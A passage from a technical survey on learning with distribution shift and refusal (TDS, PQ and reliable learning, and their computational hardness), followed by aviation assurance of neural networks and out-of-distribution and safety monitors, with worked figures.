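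Stavropoulos proves that such a test and an agnostic learner are together enough for TDS learning under the new definition. Conversely, a TDS learner of this kind can serve as the test if it is given training inputs from P that are all labelled positive. The rule "always positive" makes no mistakes on P, so if the learner accepts, its classifier labels all but a share ε of Q positive. For any rule in the class, the share of Q it labels negative can then exceed the share of P it labels negative by at most 2ε. If the class also contains the opposite of every rule, the same limit applies to positive labels.

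Under the stronger guarantee, when all the training labels are the same, the learner has to reject every shift that changes some rule's share of positive labels by more than 2ε, even if its classifier would make no mistakes on Q. This is because a rule with a few errors on P might be the right one for Q.

### Accepting slight shifts

Completeness doesn't require a learner to accept a test set unless Q equals P exactly, which almost never happens in practice. A learner can therefore reject every real test set and still satisfy the definition. A learner that uses moment matching comes close to doing this. Suppose 10,000 test inputs come from P, but a misplaced decimal point turns one measurement into 1,000. The average fourth power of that measurement rises from 3 to about 100 million, so the learner rejects the whole set. Even if the classifier got this input wrong, its error rate would rise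 by only 0.01 percentage points.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) requires a tolerant learner to accept whenever the total variation distance between the training distribution P and the test distribution Q is at most some constant multiple of ε. Its algorithm removes outliers before checking the rest of the test set. It finds the polynomial whose average square is most inflated in the test data relative to P. If the inflation is too large, there must be a cutoff for the polynomial's square above which the test data contain many times more inputs than P would produce. The algorithm removes all test inputs above this cutoff and repeats the search. If the shift is small enough, it removes only a small share of the test data.

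For every polynomial of degree ℓ, the average square over the remaining inputs only has to stay below a fixed multiple of the average square under P. This is weaker than matching the moments of P, but it is enough because the sandwiching argument needs only upper bounds on squared differences. The sandwiching polynomials have to be closer together to make up for the fixed multiple. If the classifier still answers the removed inputs, they count as possible mistakes, which is harmless as long as there are few of them.

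Total variation distance is a poor measure of which shifts are harmless, as the mushroom species example showed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore also construct universal TDS learners, which must accept a wide class of test distributions, including some far from P. For intersections of halfspaces, the learner finds the boundary from the training data and then checks whether too many test inputs lie close to it. It accepts every Q that is neither too spread out nor too concentrated in narrow regions, including distributions with several separate clusters.

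These algorithms still assume that P has a simple known form, usually Gaussian, and the distribution of medical scans does not. Rejecting a whole test set can also waste many good answers. If 5% of the hospital's scans come from a new machine and ε is 1%, even a tolerant learner may reject the whole set, whereas a PQ learner could refuse only the unfamiliar scans. The hospital could reduce the waste by sorting the scans by machine and testing each group separately, if each group is large enough.

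## The computing cost of refusal for simple classifiers

The fast tests for whole test sets work only when P is Gaussian or has some other simple form. Rejectron works for every P, but in each round it must find the rule that fits the training data and disagrees with its classifier most often, and no fast general method for this is known. Halfspaces and short logical formulas are the standard test cases for whether a learner can justify its refusals in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

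A conjunction is a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold, such as "the sender is unknown and the message mentions a prize". A DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula is a list of conjunctions, called terms, at least one of which must hold. If Q equals P and all labels are correct, halfspaces and conjunctions are easy to learn. Linear programming finds a halfspace that fits the data, and the learner finds a conjunction by keeping every condition that all the positive examples satisfy.

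### Avoiding one kind of mistake

In 2012, Kalai, Kanade and Mansour defined reliable agnostic learning for tasks in which one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A spam filter, for example, should almost never block a genuine message. There is no change of distribution and no refusal in this model, and the labels may be arbitrary. A positive reliable learner must have a false positive rate of at most ε. Its false negative rate must be within ε of the lowest rate achieved by any rule in the class that makes no false positives. (Rivest and Sloan's "reliable" learners, which are never wrong when they answer, meet a different condition.)

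Suppose 300 of 1,000 messages are spam. Rule A catches 200 of them and blocks no genuine messages, while rule B catches 290 but blocks five genuine messages. Rule A therefore makes 100 mistakes and rule B makes 15. An ordinary agnostic learner has to do about as well as B, but a reliable learner only has to match A, because A blocks no genuine messages.

A negative reliable learner does the same with the two labels swapped. Running both learners gives a selective classifier that answers when their rules agree and refuses otherwise.

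### Slice-and-Dice

Kalai and Kanade prove in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that a class is PQ-learnable in polynomial time exactly when it is reliably learnable in polynomial time, in both the positive and the negative sense. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first trains a classifier c on the labelled data from P. It then treats the inputs that c labels negative separately from those that it labels positive. For the negative ones, it works as follows:

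1. Build a dataset of inputs that c labels negative. Half come from P, with their correct labels. The other half come from Q, and the algorithm labels all of these positive.
2. Run a positive reliable learner on this dataset, and refuse every input in the negative part that the resulting rule labels positive.
3. Repeat with the remaining inputs from Q, until few remain or the new rule would refuse hardly any of them.

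The true rule makes no false positives on this dataset, because the inputs from P have their correct labels and those from Q are all labelled positive. The reliable learner must therefore do about as well as the true rule, which labels positive exactly the inputs from Q that c gets wrong. As long as many such mistakes remain, the learner finds a rule that refuses many inputs from Q. The rule refuses few inputs from P, because the learner makes almost no false positives and c is rarely wrong there. With ε = 1%, this part of the algorithm takes at most 921 rounds, and in each round the reliable learner needs a tolerance of about five in a million.

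The split by c's label is necessary. Suppose the rules are halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of a compass, and the training inputs are north (positive) and south (negative). The test inputs also include east and west, whose labels the training data do not determine. Every such boundary puts opposite points on opposite sides, so no halfspace can contain east and west and exclude north and south. But c labels only one point of each opposite pair negative, say south and west, and a halfspace can separate those two.

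Conversely, one can build a positive reliable learner from a PQ learner. The PQ learner receives the negative examples as labelled training data and the positive examples as unlabelled test inputs. The best rule without false positives fits this training data perfectly, so it can serve as the true rule. The new classifier outputs "positive" wherever the PQ learner refuses or outputs "positive". The PQ learner refuses few training inputs, so there are few false positives, and its low error on the test inputs it accepts limits the additional false negatives.

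### Between ordinary and agnostic learning

This equivalence places PQ learning between two better-known problems. It appears to be easier than agnostic learning, as parity rules show. A parity rule selects some of d yes-or-no input variables (d is not the VC dimension here) and labels an input positive if an odd number of them are "yes". If adding several training inputs bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives a new input, then adding their labels in the same way gives its label. The learner answers for all such inputs and refuses the rest, so it is never wrong. Among n+1 random inputs from P, at most d cannot be obtained from the others, so the average rejection rate on P with n training examples is at most d/(n+1). For 100 variables and 10,000 examples, that is about 1%. When some labels are wrong, as agnostic learning allows, learning parities seems so hard that several cryptographic systems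 rely on it.

PQ learning also appears to be harder than ordinary learning. Kalai and Kanade show that a fast PQ learner for conjunctions would yield a fast ordinary learner for DNF formulas. Suppose a formula with s terms labels the data. Each term is a conjunction that makes no false positives, and at least one term covers at least 1/s of the positive examples. A positive reliable learner must find a rule about as good as that term. That rule may be only slightly better than guessing, but boosting can combine many such rules into an accurate one.

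Valiant posed the problem of learning DNF formulas in 1984, and no polynomial-time algorithm was known as of May 2026. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes methods whose running time grows roughly as d^s for a formula with s terms. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) cites a 2004 algorithm by Klivans and Servedio that takes about 2^(d^(1/3)) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. A polynomial-time algorithm may not exist, since *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) derives the hardness of the problem from an assumption about pseudorandom generators.

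The hardness extends to halfspaces, because every conjunction is also a halfspace that gives a positive label when the number of satisfied conditions reaches the full count. Rejectron needs only a polynomial number of examples, so the obstacle is computing time.

### From rejecting a test set to refusing single inputs

TDS learning requires only a single decision about the whole test set. A PQ learner can make that decision by rejecting the set whenever it would refuse too many of the inputs. Klivans and colleagues proved in May 2026 that any fast TDS learner that works for every P can also be turned into a fast PQ learner.

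Suppose the TDS learner looks at m test inputs. It rejects a batch from P at most 1% of the time and a batch from Q at least, say, 2% of the time. If we replace the inputs in a batch from P one by one with inputs from Q, the probability of rejection rises by at least one percentage point over the m replacements, so at least one replacement raises it by at least 1/m of a point. We can then test a single new input by putting it in that position, filling the others with inputs from P and Q as they were at that step, and checking whether the learner accepts. This test is very weak. For m = 10,000, its advantage over guessing is on the order of one in a million.

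Ordinary boosting would strengthen the test by reweighting the data and running the TDS learner again. But the learner might accept the reweighted data and output a classifier that is accurate on those data but perhaps not on Q. Boosting would then have no new test to continue with.

Klivans and colleagues instead use the weak tests to split the input space. An input passes through many levels of tests, and at each level the result determines where it goes next. Inputs from P tend to drift one way and inputs from Q the other. At every branching point, the algorithm runs the TDS learner on only those inputs from P and Q that arrive there. If it rejects them, they supply the next weak test. Otherwise the splitting stops, and there are three kinds of region at the end:

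| Region | What the final classifier does | Why this is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The TDS learner accepts | Uses the learner's classifier for this region | Its error rate on Q is low here |
| Almost all inputs come from Q | Refuses | Little of P is lost |
| Almost all inputs come from P | Gives any answer | Few inputs from Q are affected |

The construction runs in polynomial time but is far from practical. It needs about m²·ln(1/ε) levels for the drift to exceed random variation. For m = 10,000 and ε = 1%, that is about 460 million levels, ignoring constants, and classifying one new input can require running the TDS learner at every level.

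If P can be any distribution, the equivalence implies that TDS learning of halfspaces with tolerance ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. Even intersections of two are hard to learn. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gives the first algorithm for them that beats exponential time, and it still takes about 2^√d steps, ignoring logarithms.

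The difficulty remains even when inputs must lie a minimum distance, called a margin, from the boundary, because conjunctions already have a margin. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) cites a lower bound of about 2^√d for intersections of √d halfspaces with small whole-number weights, which also have a margin. This bound applies to statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages. The fast TDS algorithms assume a Gaussian P, and some assumption about P is unavoidable unless these old problems have fast solutions.

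### Asking for labels

The hardness disappears for halfspaces if the learner can query the label of any input it chooses. Klivans and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that works for every P and Q and makes all its queries before it sees any test inputs.

Suppose the boundary passes through the origin. The learner draws random Gaussian points, asks for their labels, reverses the sign of the points labelled negative, and averages the results. The average is a vector almost perpendicular to the boundary, so it gives an estimate of the boundary. If the estimate is accurate enough, every input of length 1 that lies at least a certain distance from the estimated boundary must be on the same side of the true one, so the learner answers for those inputs.

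Many training inputs may lie too close to the boundary for the learner to answer them. The learner therefore applies a Forster transform, a change of coordinates that spreads the unanswered inputs more evenly over all directions. At least 1/(4d) of them are then far enough from the boundary for the learner to answer. It repeats the process on the rest until it has answered nearly all of the training sample. New inputs go through the same steps, and the learner refuses any that it cannot answer at any step.

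All the answers are correct with high probability over the queries, so the algorithm meets Rivest and Sloan's stricter definition. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett had proved an exponential lower bound for such learners with label queries, but they allowed queries only within a ball of limited size.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still need a great many queries. For ten variables, ε = 1% and δ = 0.01, the algorithm as written takes up to 212 rounds of about 11 million queries each, or more than two billion labels, although a more careful analysis might show that far fewer are enough. Someone must also be able to label the points the algorithm chooses. This is possible for seeds, which a laboratory can test at any temperature, but not for medical scans if the algorithm chooses random numbers that a radiologist cannot label.

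### Removing outliers when P is known

The other way to avoid the hardness is to assume that P is simple. In 2024, Goel and colleagues, whose tolerant TDS learner removes outliers before deciding whether to accept the test set, used this assumption to obtain the first efficient PQ algorithms. Every previously known PQ algorithm for halfspaces with a Gaussian P took time exponential in some power of d.

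In PQ learning, the cutoffs that remove outliers also serve as rules for refusing future inputs. The refusal rate on P is at most α·D + ε/2, where D is the total variation distance between P and Q, and the developer chooses α. A smaller α means fewer refusals, but it also loosens the limit on the polynomials' average squares, because that limit is proportional to 1/α.

When a single halfspace labels every input correctly and P is Gaussian, the running time grows like d^(log(1/ε)). In the agnostic case, where no halfspace has to be perfect, it grows like d^(1/ε⁴), ignoring logarithms. At ε = 1%, leaving out constants, the exponents are about 5 and 100 million, respectively.

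For DNF formulas of size s on d uniformly random yes-or-no variables, the time grows like d^√s, because the method needs sandwiching polynomials with a small average squared gap between them, and the best known ones have a degree of about √s. A degree of about log² s is enough if only the average gap, rather than the average squared gap, has to be small.

### Iterative Chow Filtering

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) showed in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* that a small average gap is enough for PQ learning. This condition was already known to be enough for TDS learning, where the learner checks that averages weighted by the classifier's label, called Chow parameters, match under P and Q.

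A PQ learner cannot always make the fractions of P and Q that a classifier labels positive match by refusing inputs. Suppose P is uniform between −1 and 1, Q is uniform between 0 and 1, and the classifier labels inputs of 0 or more positive. It then labels half of P positive and all of Q. Refusing inputs between 0 and 1 would not bring these fractions closer unless the learner also refused a large part of P. But the learner has no reason to refuse anything, because every input in Q also occurs in P and is at most twice as common under Q.

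Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore replace matching with an upper limit. The limit applies to the average of every low-degree polynomial that is never negative, counting inputs as zero unless the classifier labels them positive. The average over accepted inputs from Q may be at most about R times the average under P. The same must hold for inputs labelled negative. In the example, R = 2 is enough without any refusals.

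The learner first trains a classifier by fitting a polynomial to the labels. It then enforces the limit with a filtering loop:

1. Consider only polynomials whose average size under P is small on one side of the classifier (the inputs labelled positive, or those labelled negative). Find the polynomial and side with the largest average over the test inputs not yet refused.
2. If this average is small, stop.
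3. Otherwise, find a cutoff that the polynomial's size exceeds at least R times as often among the remaining test inputs as under P, counting only inputs on that side. Refuse all of these inputs and return to step 1.

Suppose 30% of Q in the example moves to x = 10. The polynomial x² then averages about 30 over the test inputs labelled positive, but 1/6 under P. With a cutoff of 1 on x², the learner refuses the new inputs and none from P. A TDS learner that checks moments would reject the whole test set.

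Each refused region is at least R times as probable under Q as under P, apart from sampling error. The regions do not overlap, so their probabilities under Q sum to at most 1, and the rejection rate on P is therefore at most about 1/R. The sandwiching polynomials keep the error on accepted inputs low. The upper polynomial is at least 1 wherever the true label is positive, so its average over the inputs that the classifier labels negative limits the share of false negatives. The lower polynomial limits false positives in the same way.

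If the developer chooses a limit η on the rejection rate and sets R = 1/η, the accepted error on Q is at most

λ_Q + (λ_P + opt)/η + ε.

Here λ_P and λ_Q are the error rates on P and Q of the rule that minimizes their sum, and opt is the lowest error rate of any rule on P. If the best rule has an error rate of 0.01% on both distributions, setting η to 1.4% limits the rejection rate and the accepted error to about 1.4% each, plus ε. The corresponding limits for Rejectron were 5.7% and 2.9%, but they hold for every P.

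The new method also reduces the running time for several classes, shown here for a fixed tolerance and rejection rate and without constants:

| Rules | P | Earlier PQ algorithms | Iterative Chow Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform yes-or-no variables | d^√s | d^(log² s) |
| Sign of a polynomial of degree 2 | Uniform yes-or-no variables | 2^d | Polynomial in d |
| Sign of a polynomial of any fixed degree | Gaussian | Exponential in a power of d | Polynomial in d |
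| Any combination of a fixed number of halfspaces | Log-concave (a family that includes the Gaussian) | None | Polynomial in d |

For DNF formulas, this nearly matches the time known for ordinary learning with the same P. However, the result is asymptotic. For a formula of size one million, the exponent falls from 1,000 to about 190, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants. With 100 variables, 100^190 steps would still be far more than the 10³⁰ possible inputs. By this estimate, the bound improves on listing every input only above about two thousand variables.

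Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient PQ learning requires sandwiching polynomials at all.

### Two halfspaces and Gaussian data

Reliable, PQ and TDS learning are equivalent when P can be any distribution, but the proofs do not keep a simple P simple. Slice-and-Dice gives the reliable learner a mixture that is half Q, and the region-splitting method restricts P to irregular regions. A Gaussian P is no longer Gaussian after either step, so one of these problems could be much easier than the others for Gaussian data.

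Reliable learning of halfspaces takes less computation than agnostic learning when the inputs are Gaussian. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis, 2024) gives a reliable learner for this setting. The exponent of the dimension d in its running time grows only like log(1/ε), where ε is the excess error. For agnostic learning, the exponent grows like 1/ε², and there is strong evidence that no algorithm can do better.

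*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, November 2026) extended the result. A multi-index model is a rule that depends on only a few directions in the input space, such as an intersection of a few halfspaces. For intersections of k halfspaces, the paper's negative reliable learner has an exponent of order log(k/ε). The learner uses only the examples labelled positive. These are also positive under the rule it has to match, because that rule makes no false negatives. This reduces the task to learning from positive examples with a known reference distribution, a setting that Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis had studied. The algorithm divides the space into thin strips. Within each strip, the low-order moments of the data in the remaining directions nearly match those of a Gaussian.

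They also prove that PQ and TDS learning do not become easier in the same way. Even for intersections of two halfspaces with a Gaussian P, every statistical query algorithm needs either an exponent of order 1/ε² or an exponential number of queries. Ignoring constants, the exponent at ε = 1% is 10,000, compared with about 5 for log(1/ε). Unlike the limits that Stavropoulos derived from agnostic learning, this bound holds even when some rule in the class is always right.

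In the proof, the positive inputs are those in a slab, the intersection of two halfspaces that face each other. The slab is so thin that the training data contain almost no positive inputs. Q is Gaussian in every direction except the one across the slab, where it puts more than 20ε of its probability exactly in the middle. The learner must detect this, because otherwise it would label those inputs negative, as it does nearly all of P. But the moments of Q can match those of a Gaussian up to a high order. For example, a variable that is 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, has the same first five moments as a standard Gaussian. A distribution with just over 20% of its probability at zero can match the first 73. To detect the difference, the learner would need moments of a still higher order, in an unknown direction among d dimensions.

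The separation is limited in two ways. The fast reliable learner for intersections avoids only false negatives, whereas the general equivalence requires a learner for each kind of mistake, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from avoiding only one kind. The lower bound also covers only statistical query algorithms, which work from approximate averages. Other algorithms can be more powerful. The method for parity rules, for example, combines individual examples exactly, which cannot be done with approximate averages.

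### The distance to deep networks

A halfspace is roughly what a single unit of a neural network computes, and three units are enough for an intersection of two halfspaces. Deep networks can have many millions of units. The hardness results apply to them too, because a fast PQ learner for any class of networks that includes all conjunctions would also be a fast PQ learner for conjunctions. The fast algorithms do not carry over, because they need low-degree sandwiching polynomials and a simple P, such as a Gaussian, and neither photographs nor text follow a Gaussian distribution. The polynomials would also be very large. A degree-four polynomial in the 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image has about 16 billion coefficients.

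Developers could still run Slice-and-Dice with neural networks. Kalai and Kanade think it would be easy to implement with standard classifiers, for example by giving negative examples a much higher weight to prevent false positives. Network training often finds good rules, but no theorem guarantees that it finds the best one, and the limits on wrong answers for both Rejectron and Slice-and-Dice depend on finding the best rule. If the search misses a rule that contradicts the classifier, the algorithm stops too early and answers inputs that it should have refused. A developer can measure the rejection rate on held-out inputs from P, but cannot count the wrong answers on Q without labels.

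## Neural networks in aircraft and vehicles

None of the efficient algorithms with refusal guarantees works for the networks that process camera images. Engineers who want such networks in aircraft therefore combine an error bound that holds under declared operating conditions with a monitor that rejects inputs outside those conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which develops the EU's aviation safety rules, worked out this approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software, in two joint projects completed in March 2020 and May 2021.

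### Learning assurance

Engineers can normally trace aircraft software back to written requirements, but they can't trace a neural network's weights this way because training sets those weights from data. Learning assurance is a process that instead supplies evidence about the data and the training. EASA described the report on the first project as a major step in defining learning assurance.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), the updated report on the second project, summarizes the steps. Developers derive data requirements from the system's requirements and collect separate sets for training, validation and testing. They train candidate networks, choose one, and evaluate it on the test set. Then they have to show that it performs as well on the aircraft's computer, which may need a compressed version of the network. Finally, an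 independent check confirms that the data met the requirements.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, which can include the weather, the location and the time of day. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car that recognizes traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it, though the car may still fail to recognize the sign if few training images show it. Safety claims hold only inside the domain, so the system has to detect when it has left.

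An error bound also requires a probability distribution over the domain, which plays the role of P. The bound used by Cima and colleagues has the form

average error in operation < average error measured in development + ε,

where ε shrinks as the dataset grows. It holds only if the development data and the inputs in operation are all independent draws from P.

A network can have a low average error and still do badly in part of its domain, so Cima and colleagues recommend also measuring the error on separate parts. They also recommend examining what the network has learned. One of Daedalean's networks mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed a type of helicopter whose rotor rests on a cone-shaped part.

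### Detecting other aircraft

The second project's main example is a system that looks for nearby aircraft and drones. A camera on the nose takes 12-megapixel images, and conventional software cuts them into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network draws boxes around flying objects in each tile. A conventional tracking program then links the boxes across successive images. The domain covers flights in clear daylight, at least 300 feet above the ground.

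Cima and colleagues propose several monitors for this system. Altitude, speed, location and time of day are single numbers, so standard statistical tests can compare their distribution with the expected one. Other tests measure the brightness and contrast of an image, and they also check separate parts of it because the sun may blind the camera in only one area.

These measurements may miss many kinds of unfamiliar image. Most statistical tests cannot handle a whole tile, which consists of 786,432 numbers, so a developer can compress each image to a few numbers and test those. If the compressed data do not follow the expected distribution, neither do the images. But the compressed data may follow it even when the images do not, because compression may discard the difference. According to the report, developers should therefore quantify the probability that the monitor will fail to detect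 out-of-distribution data. The report gives no figure for this probability, and its public version omits the fault-tree analysis for confidentiality.

The report's classification of failures shows how much a successful refusal is worth. From least to most severe, the classes are minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic:

| Traffic detection stops working | Pilot uses the information | Aircraft flies itself |
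|---|---|---|
| System reports it, no other aircraft is a threat | Minor | Minor |
| System reports it, another aircraft is a threat | Minor | Hazardous |
| System does not report it, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| System does not report it, another aircraft is a threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

A warning lowers the severity in every case. When the threat is another aircraft, a warning lowers the severity by two classes if a pilot can look out of the window instead, but by only one if the threatened aircraft flies itself.

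### How much testing the argument needs

Suppose the system spends a share α of its operating hours outside the domain, and the monitor fails to raise an alarm in a share m of those hours. If e is the rate of undetected failures inside the domain, then

undetected failures per hour ≤ e + α·m.

This counts every missed hour outside the domain as a failure. The formula omits false alarms, although they make the system less useful.

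Suppose the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that there is at most one undetected failure per 100,000 hours. The developer allows half of this rate for each term and divides δ equally among the three quantities. By the held-out bound, the following tests are enough if none of them turns up a failure:

| Quantity | Required limit | Test hours |
|---|---|---|
| Failures inside the domain (e) | 5 per million hours | 819,000 inside the domain |
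| Time outside the domain (α) | 0.1% | 4,100 of ordinary operation, all inside the domain |
| Missed detections (m) | 0.5% | 819 outside the domain, all detected |

Verifying the second term takes far fewer hours because it is the product of two moderate limits. Without a monitor, m would be 1, and the developer would need 819,000 hours of operation without leaving the domain.

However, the 819 hours outside the domain must be a random sample of the unfamiliar conditions the aircraft will meet. Tests in fog would not show that the monitor detects volcanic ash. A developer who could collect a representative sample could also add it to the training data and enlarge the domain.

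The first term is hard to test for a different reason, which is the flight time required. The 819,000 hours amount to 93 years of continuous flight. Aviation guidance commonly uses a target of one in a billion hours for catastrophic failures, and testing to that target would take 10,000 times as long.

Testing single images appears to require much less data. Suppose the tracking program loses an aircraft only if the network misses it in three successive images. About 300 independent test images without a miss support, at 95% confidence, a miss rate of at most 1% per image. If misses in successive images are independent, the probability of three in a row is at most one in a million.

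But the 1% could all be dark helicopters in front of dark forests, which the network misses in every image. The tracking program would then lose one aircraft in a hundred. Cima and colleagues warn that errors are likely to persist from one image to the next where training data are scarce or the task is harder. They ask developers to test for such regions and remove them as far as possible.

Relying on the monitor alone would avoid the need for an error bound inside the domain. The industry standard ASTM F3269-17, written for drones, describes a trusted monitor that switches from an untrusted component to a simple backup. This can work for an aircraft taxiing on the ground, which can usually stop. EASA does not recognize the standard as a way to comply with its rules. Cima and colleagues object that an aircraft in flight may have no simple safe action available, and that recognizing danger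 may take a system as complex as the one being monitored. They add that even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, however frequent, and would not make the system do its job.

### EASA's current position

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 covers machine learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA presents it as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. EASA (2024) lists several of these objectives in conference slides. Applicants should define the parameters of the operational design domain and check that the datasets are appropriate for it. They should provide "quantifiable generalisation guarantees", which may support the safety case, and verify the expected bounds on the test set. They should also test the model's robustness in adverse conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario,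 Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) cites the concept paper as support for monitoring out-of-distribution inputs as well.

EASA has since begun formal rulemaking. It published its first proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements. The news site Unmanned Airspace reported that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also lists a third issue of the concept paper for the phase that runs until 2027.

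### A bound for the detector

In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran (2023) try to bound the probability of a missed detection without using any unfamiliar images. Their detector uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short code and can generate new images from random codes. They trained it on 1,600 images from the driving simulator CARLA, all showing the same stretch of road in dry, bright conditions. Images with rain, low brightness or a different road count as unfamiliar.

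The detector compares the code of a new image with those of 200 familiar calibration images. It rejects the image if too few calibration codes lie nearby. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the detector should reject about 2.75% of familiar images.

To obtain the bound, Prashant and Easwaran draw N random codes from the distribution that the autoencoder has learned and count how many the detector rejects. If it rejects r of them, the basic version of the bound is

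ε = (r + L + √(L² + 2rL)) / N, where L = ln(1/δ).

The version they use multiplies r by 0.9725 because they expect 2.75% of the rejections to be mistaken. In one run with 100,000 codes and δ = 0.000001, the detector rejected 4.30% of them, and they report a bound of 4.57%.

They assume that the calibration images are exchangeable with the training images, that the data in use come from the same source as the training data, and that the data contain regularities a model can learn. They conclude that the detector accepts an unfamiliar image with probability below ε.

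This conclusion does not follow. The random codes represent familiar images, so r measures false alarms, not missed detections. A detector that accepted everything would miss every unfamiliar image, yet in the same test it would have r = 0 and a bound of about 0.03%. The method therefore bounds unnecessary refusals inside the domain, provided that the autoencoder's distribution is close to P, but it gives no information about m.

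Even as a bound on false alarms, the adjusted formula fails for large samples, because it approaches 97.25% of the true rejection rate as N grows. For the paper's run with a million codes, the formula gives 4.31% (the paper prints 4.33%), just below the observed 4.32%.

A simulator offers a direct way to bound m. If the developer generated 300 random rainy scenes and the detector rejected them all, the held-out bound would limit missed detections to 1% at 95% confidence. That limit would apply only to rain as the simulator produces it.

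### Three monitors for a runway camera

Dario and colleagues tested monitors on a network that draws a box around the runway in images taken during landing. All the images were synthetic, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 2,212 images of 79 other runways for testing. They kept all images of a runway in the same set because images of the same runway are too similar to count as independent tests. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images under a strict standard, which required its box to overlap the true one by at least 70%.

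The domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the limits for a normal approach. The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the number of edges and rejects images with extreme values. The model monitor examines values inside the network and rejects an image if they differ from those recorded during correct detections in training.

Dario and colleagues report how many wrong and how many correct results each monitor refused. From these figures one can calculate the selective risk:

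| Monitor | Images refused | Refused images that the network got wrong | Accepted error | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 20.5% | 22% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| Image | 19.1% | 21% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Model | 10.6% | 38% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors removed about half of the errors, and each caught errors the others missed. But refusing 40.8% of the images at random would have reduced the share of all images that were accepted and that the network got wrong to 12.0%. On these images, the domain and image monitors were hardly better than random refusal at finding the network's mistakes.

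The image monitor did better on deliberately degraded images, though not always. With the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the image monitor rejected all of the images while the model monitor rejected only 13%. In the thickest fog, the network was still right on 71% of images, but the image monitor rejected 95% of the images. With medium frosted blur, the network's error rate rose to 39%, but the image monitor rejected 19% of images, the same share as for ordinary images, so it had not detected the blur.

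Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors refuse too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems. They also argue for using the monitors in sequence, because the model monitor refuses few results on ordinary images but is unreliable on degraded ones.

### Monitoring safety instead of novelty

The fog images illustrate a more basic objection, that a system can handle many unfamiliar inputs correctly and still fail on familiar ones. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, demonstrate the first point with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained a small network to control the cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the movements became very improbable compared with those in training, yet the network kept the pole upright.

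They therefore propose monitoring the safety requirement itself. In one test, a simulated model car drives through corridors and must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. A second network predicts the car's next five positions from its last five. The monitor calculates the smallest predicted distance from a wall, subtracts 0.3 metres, and raises an alarm if the margin is below a threshold C.

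The monitor adjusts C by adaptive conformal prediction, the method that Lee tried on the supply-chain records. This method relies on prompt feedback and doesn't need the distribution to stay constant. The monitor receives the actual margin five steps after each prediction. With the settings that Lin and colleagues chose, predictions overestimate the margin by more than C in at most a fraction 0.1 + 21/T of the steps in a run of T steps. The runs with the model car lasted at most 200 steps. The limit is about 20% for 200 steps and falls to 11% for 2,100 steps.

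They also retrained the predictor on trajectories where it had made large errors. The tests included a second simulation, in which a racing car trained with one other vehicle on the track met up to five:

| Change after training | Violations predicted, ordinary conformal prediction | Adaptive | Adaptive, with retraining | Correct alarms, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model car loses 5 of its 21 distance sensor beams | 56% | 56% | 94% | 76% |
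| Strong noise in the model car's sensor | 90% | 96% | 98% | 79% |
| Up to five other vehicles on the race track | 90% | 97% | 98% | 59% |

With the missing beams, all of the improvement came from retraining, which is possible only after the system has driven under the new conditions. Before retraining, the monitor missed 44% of violations.

The guarantee is also much weaker than aviation would need. It limits the average rate of overly optimistic predictions over all time steps, so these predictions could all occur in the few steps before a collision. The monitor can detect such a mistake only afterwards.

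Finally, Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has the exact positions of the car and every obstacle. A landing system could check its own position by satellite navigation, but Daedalean's system is also meant to find aircraft that do not broadcast their positions. If its network misses one, a safety monitor that relies on the network's output will not predict a collision with it.
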